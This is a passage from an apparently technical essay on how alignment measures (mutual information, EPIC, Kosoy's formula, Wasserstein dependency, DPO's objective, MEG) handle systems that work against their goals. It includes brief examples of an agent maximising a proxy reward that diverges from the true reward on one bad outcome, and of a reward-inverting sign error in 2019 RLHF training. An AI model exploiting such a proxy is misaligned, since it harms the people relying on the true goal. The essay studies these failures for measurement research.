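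Unlike mutual information, optimisation power can be calculated from a single case and a single goal, so it would have registered the sign error at OpenAI, where the goal was always positive sentiment. To measure how strongly a system works against a goal, an observer can count the outcomes no better than the actual one, rather than those at least as good. For a courier who always fails, this gives log₂ (4/3) = 0.415 bits.

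This measure depends on how the observer counts possible outcomes, and it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The right medicine with every packaging detail wrong earns 93 points and scores 1 bit, because 128 of the pharmacy's 256 possible orders are at least as good. The wrong medicine in perfect packaging earns only 7 points but scores almost the same, 0.99 bits, because 129 orders are at least as good. Improving an order from 99 points to 100 adds 3 bits.

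### Comparing reward functions

The sign also matters when designers compare one reward function with another before any system acts on it. EPIC, a distance by Gleave and co-workers, serves this purpose. It first removes differences that never affect which policy is best, such as extra rewards for progress that cancel out over a whole task. It then calculates the ordinary correlation, ρ, between the two functions over a sample of situations and actions, and converts it to a distance:

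D = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves the distance unchanged, while multiplying it by a negative number does not.

| Proxy compared with the true reward | Mutual information with the true reward | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | maximal | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.71 |
| Exact negative | maximal | 1 |

The inverted proxy in Marklund and colleagues' theorem carries all the information, yet on this scale it lies as far from the true reward as possible. To use this scale, the designer must be able to calculate the true reward for every sampled case and must choose a sample that covers the cases that matter.

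An agent can also choose a bad outcome when the EPIC distance between its proxy reward and the true reward is small. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes, half with a true reward of +1 and half with −1. The proxy matches the true reward on all of them except one bad outcome, which it scores +2. The correlation is 0.996 and the distance only 0.05, but an agent that maximises the proxy will choose that bad outcome. EPIC also compares only goals. A planner that minimises reward, like the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, can have exactly the right reward function, and so a distance of zero, and still do the worst thing every time.

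### Whether zero-sum players are the most opposed

The same difference between what someone wants and what they do arises in game theory. In the LessWrong post *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner asked how to measure the alignment of two players who each choose between two actions. A table gives both players' payoffs for each of the four combinations. Turner started from the idea that players seem most aligned if their payoffs are always identical, and least aligned if their payoffs always add up to the same sum, so that one player's gain is the other's loss.

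One proposed measure is the correlation between the two players' payoffs. It is +1 for identical payoffs, 0 if each player's payoff depends only on that player's own action, and −1, the minimum, for a zero-sum game. But the correlation is the same for both players, even if one always helps and the other never does. It also weights all combinations of actions equally, including those no sensible player would choose.

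Turner accepted a different answer, by Vanessa Kosoy, which rates what player B does for player A:

alignment of B with A = (A's expected payoff − worst) / (best − worst)

"Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest expected payoffs that B could have given A, with A's strategy held fixed. The formula doesn't use B's payoffs.

In a game where two players each show a coin, A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ. If A shows heads, a selfish B shows tails and gets an alignment score of 0, while a generous B shows heads and gets 1. The payoff table is the same in both cases, and the players' payoffs have a correlation of −1. As Turner noted in reply to Kosoy, perfect alignment is therefore possible in a zero-sum game, and alignment is 0 only if B plays to win.

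The extreme can also arise when the players' interests overlap. In a stag hunt, two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it. A hunter who chooses a hare always gets one, while a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Turner describes a partner who abandons the stag even though the other hunter is pursuing it. This lowers the partner's own payoff and leaves the other hunter with the lowest possible payoff, so Kosoy's formula gives 0.

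Another commenter objected that the payoffs already show whether players are aligned, because players in a zero-sum game have opposed interests by definition. That is right about their interests, but the objection assumes that players pursue them competently. An incompetent player may help an opponent or harm someone whose interests it shares. Kosoy's measure is more useful for judging a system by its outcomes.

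The commenters also disagreed about a game in which every outcome gives both players a payoff of 1. The payoffs are identical and have a constant sum, so the game meets both of Turner's descriptions. One commenter considered the players perfectly aligned because every outcome is the best possible. Kosoy's formula gives 0/0, and Kosoy preferred to leave the value undefined because B can neither help nor harm A.

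For couriers, the formula rescales goal achievement so that the maximiser scores 1 and the minimiser 0. The score for acting at random then varies with the task. It is 1/4 for the courier with four houses and 0.52 for a robot that stops at random on the straight track. The mirror-image robot on that track scores 0.27, and we can tell that it works against its goal only by comparing that score with 0.52.

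### Distances between outcomes

Measures based on distance seem to restore the sign with less information from the designer, who only has to specify how far apart the outcomes are. One example is the Wasserstein dependency measure, which the robots trained with METRA maximise. It measures how far probability has to move to make outcomes independent of goals. In the version used here, probability may move between outcomes but not between goals.

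For the pharmacy robots, let two orders be 93 points apart if they contain different medicines, plus 1 point for each difference in packaging.

| Robot | Points above chance | I(G;S) | Wasserstein dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets everything right | 50 | 8 bits | 50 |
| Gets the medicine right, packs at random | 46.5 | 1 bit | 46.5 |
| Gets the packaging right, picks the medicine at random | 3.5 | 7 bits | 3.5 |
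| Gets the packaging right, always picks the wrong medicine | −43 | 8 bits | 50 |

The distance corrects how much each bit counts, so the robot that always gets the medicine right now scores far above the one that gets only the packaging right. For the first three robots, the distance equals the number of points above chance. But it does not restore the sign, because the robot in the last row, which always gives patients the wrong medicine, scores the same as a perfect one.

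The result is worse on the straight track, where the minimiser gets the highest score, 3.5, because it uses the two stops that are farthest apart. The robot that stops at the right station and the mirror image both score 2.625. An indifferent robot scores zero, as it does with mutual information. A distance between two outcomes doesn't specify which of them anyone wants, so a designer who relies on distance still needs an anchor.

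The reward for goal-conditioned robots distinguishes alignment from anti-alignment because it uses the distance between the outcome and the goal. To calculate that distance, a designer has to place goals and outcomes in the same space, which determines which outcome matches each goal.

### Labels for better and worse answers

For language models, the information that restores the sign usually comes from people who compare answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019, first fits a reward function to these comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward function and trains the model directly on the comparisons.

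*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, interprets both methods as maximising mutual information. It treats the preferred answers as coming from a "chosen" model and the rejected answers as coming from a "rejected" model. Training should then raise the trained model's mutual information with the chosen model and lower it with the rejected one.

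Taken literally, this objective would not fix the sign. A model that reliably gave the opposite of every preferred answer could share as much information with the chosen model as one that gave the preferred answers themselves. The sign enters during the derivation. The exact expression for the information shared with the chosen model does not contain any rejected answers. To get a usable bound, the paper replaces the chosen model in one term with an even mixture of chosen and rejected answers. After further simplification, the score for a single comparison is

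log σ(T(chosen) − T(rejected))

where T is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. In DPO, the reward for answer y to prompt x is β log [π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)], which measures how much more probable the answer has become than it was in the original model, ρ. The constant β is positive. Exchanging the labels "chosen" and "rejected" reverses the difference between the rewards, and training then pushes the model the other way.

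This score implicitly uses a fixed decoder. For each pair of answers, the unknown goal is which one people prefer, and its entropy is 1 bit if the preferred answer is equally likely to come first or second. The decoder predicts that people prefer the answer with the higher reward, with probability σ(difference in reward). J is 1 bit plus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the decoder assigns to the answer people actually prefer.

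| Reward of the preferred answer minus reward of the rejected one | Probability the decoder gives to the correct label | J |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | +0.82 bits |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| −2 | 0.12 | −2.07 bits |

An indifferent model scores exactly zero here, because equal rewards give the decoder no basis for favoring one goal over another. The sign depends on β being positive, just as the usual model of imperfect human choice depends on people doing better than chance.

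Labels require less from a designer than a utility does, because they only record which of two answers is better, not how good each one is. A single label therefore doesn't show how much is at stake. If most comparisons in the pharmacy concerned box colours, most of the training signal would too. The labels must also reach the training code with the right sign, which they did not at OpenAI in 2019.

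The 2026 submission identifies another limit. The mutual information estimate provides no signal for learning an answer to which the original model gives zero probability, and only a weak signal when the probability is tiny. The submission proposes a different estimator to keep training from making preferred answers less likely along with rejected ones, and it reports competitive or better results on reasoning and mathematics tests. The new training objective still treats preferred and rejected answers differently, so it depends on the labels as much as DPO does.

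### Knowing the utility and ignoring the sign

A measure can use a complete utility and still fail to distinguish pursuing a goal from defeating it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, introduce maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well the assumption that a system is optimising a given utility predicts its behaviour. For every level of average utility that a system could attain, they take the most random policy that attains it. MEG is the advantage of the best of these policies over uniform guessing when it comes to predicting what the system does. For a single decision d with n options in situation s,

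MEG = highest average of log π′(d|s) − log (1/n), over these policies π′

In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time has a MEG of 0.19 in natural units, or 0.28 bits.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG in bits | MEG with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | +1 |
| 80% | 0.28 | +0.28 |
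| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| 0% | 1 | −1 |

The middle column shows the U-shaped curve again. Some of the utility levels are below chance, so some of the policies systematically avoid the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves MEG unchanged. They also prove that a policy reaches the maximum MEG if it is the single best policy or the single worst one.

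"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proposes a measure, MEG, that gives a mouse that always misses the cheese the same score as one that always finds it. This is intended, because MEG is meant to show how unlikely it is that a system's performance on a utility is an accident, and the two results are equally unlikely to be accidental. The paper mentions that multiplying MEG by the sign of the difference between the system's average utility and a random policy's would make it negative for a system that does worse than chance, but keeps the unsigned version for simplicity.

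For a courier who either succeeds or fails, MEG reduces to Wolpaw's formula for brain–computer interfaces. With the sign added, it matches the measure Hill and colleagues use, so a courier who has four houses to choose from and is always wrong gets −0.415 bits.

Considering only policies that do at least as well as chance would also restore a sign. The best prediction for the mouse that avoids the cheese would then be a uniform guess, and its MEG would be zero. The mouse would get no credit for avoiding the cheese, but MEG would no longer distinguish it from a mouse that wanders at random.

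### Why report two numbers

The obvious objection to most of these repairs is that a designer who knows the utility doesn't need them, because average utility already has the right sign and the right weight for every outcome. This is correct for anyone choosing which courier to hire tomorrow, who should compare couriers by goal achievement even if a score in bits ranks them differently.

Goal achievement alone does not show why a system does badly. Reporting mutual information alongside it distinguishes a system that lacks information about the goal from one that has the information and uses it wrongly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) similarly separates capabilities from alignment and studies how the two combine to affect welfare, though mutual information is a much narrower quantity than capability.

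The last column of the table below gives the share of parcels that would reach the right address if a helper moved each one from where the courier left it to the house it was most likely meant for.

| Courier with four houses | Goal achievement | I(G;S) | After the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the address | 1/4 | 0 bits | 1/4 |
| Serves one house correctly, rotates the other three | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1 |
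| Picks a wrong house at random | 0 | 0.415 bits | 1/3 |
| Follows a misprinted map | 0 | 2 bits | 1 |

The first two couriers look equally useless if the sender reports only goal achievement, but the first needs to start reading addresses, while the second already reads them perfectly and needs a new map. A sender who looked only at mutual information could not tell the second and fourth couriers from a flawless one.

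The last column would be a better guide to repairs than mutual information, but to calculate it the sender has to know both the utility and how often each address goes with each destination. Mutual information requires only those frequencies, and it sets an upper limit on what any correction can achieve. With four equally common addresses and 0.415 bits, no correction could bring more than about 61 percent of the parcels to the right house. The actual limit for the courier who picks a wrong house at random is lower, at 33 percent.

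A fixed decoder can distinguish a courier who ignores addresses from one who usually delivers to the wrong house. Suppose there are two houses and the decoder expects 90 percent of deliveries to be correct. The courier who ignores addresses scores 0 − 0.737 bits, and the one who is right 10 percent of the time scores 0.531 − 2.536 bits. The first number in each difference is the information the deliveries carry about the addresses, and the second is the penalty for taking the deliveries at face value.
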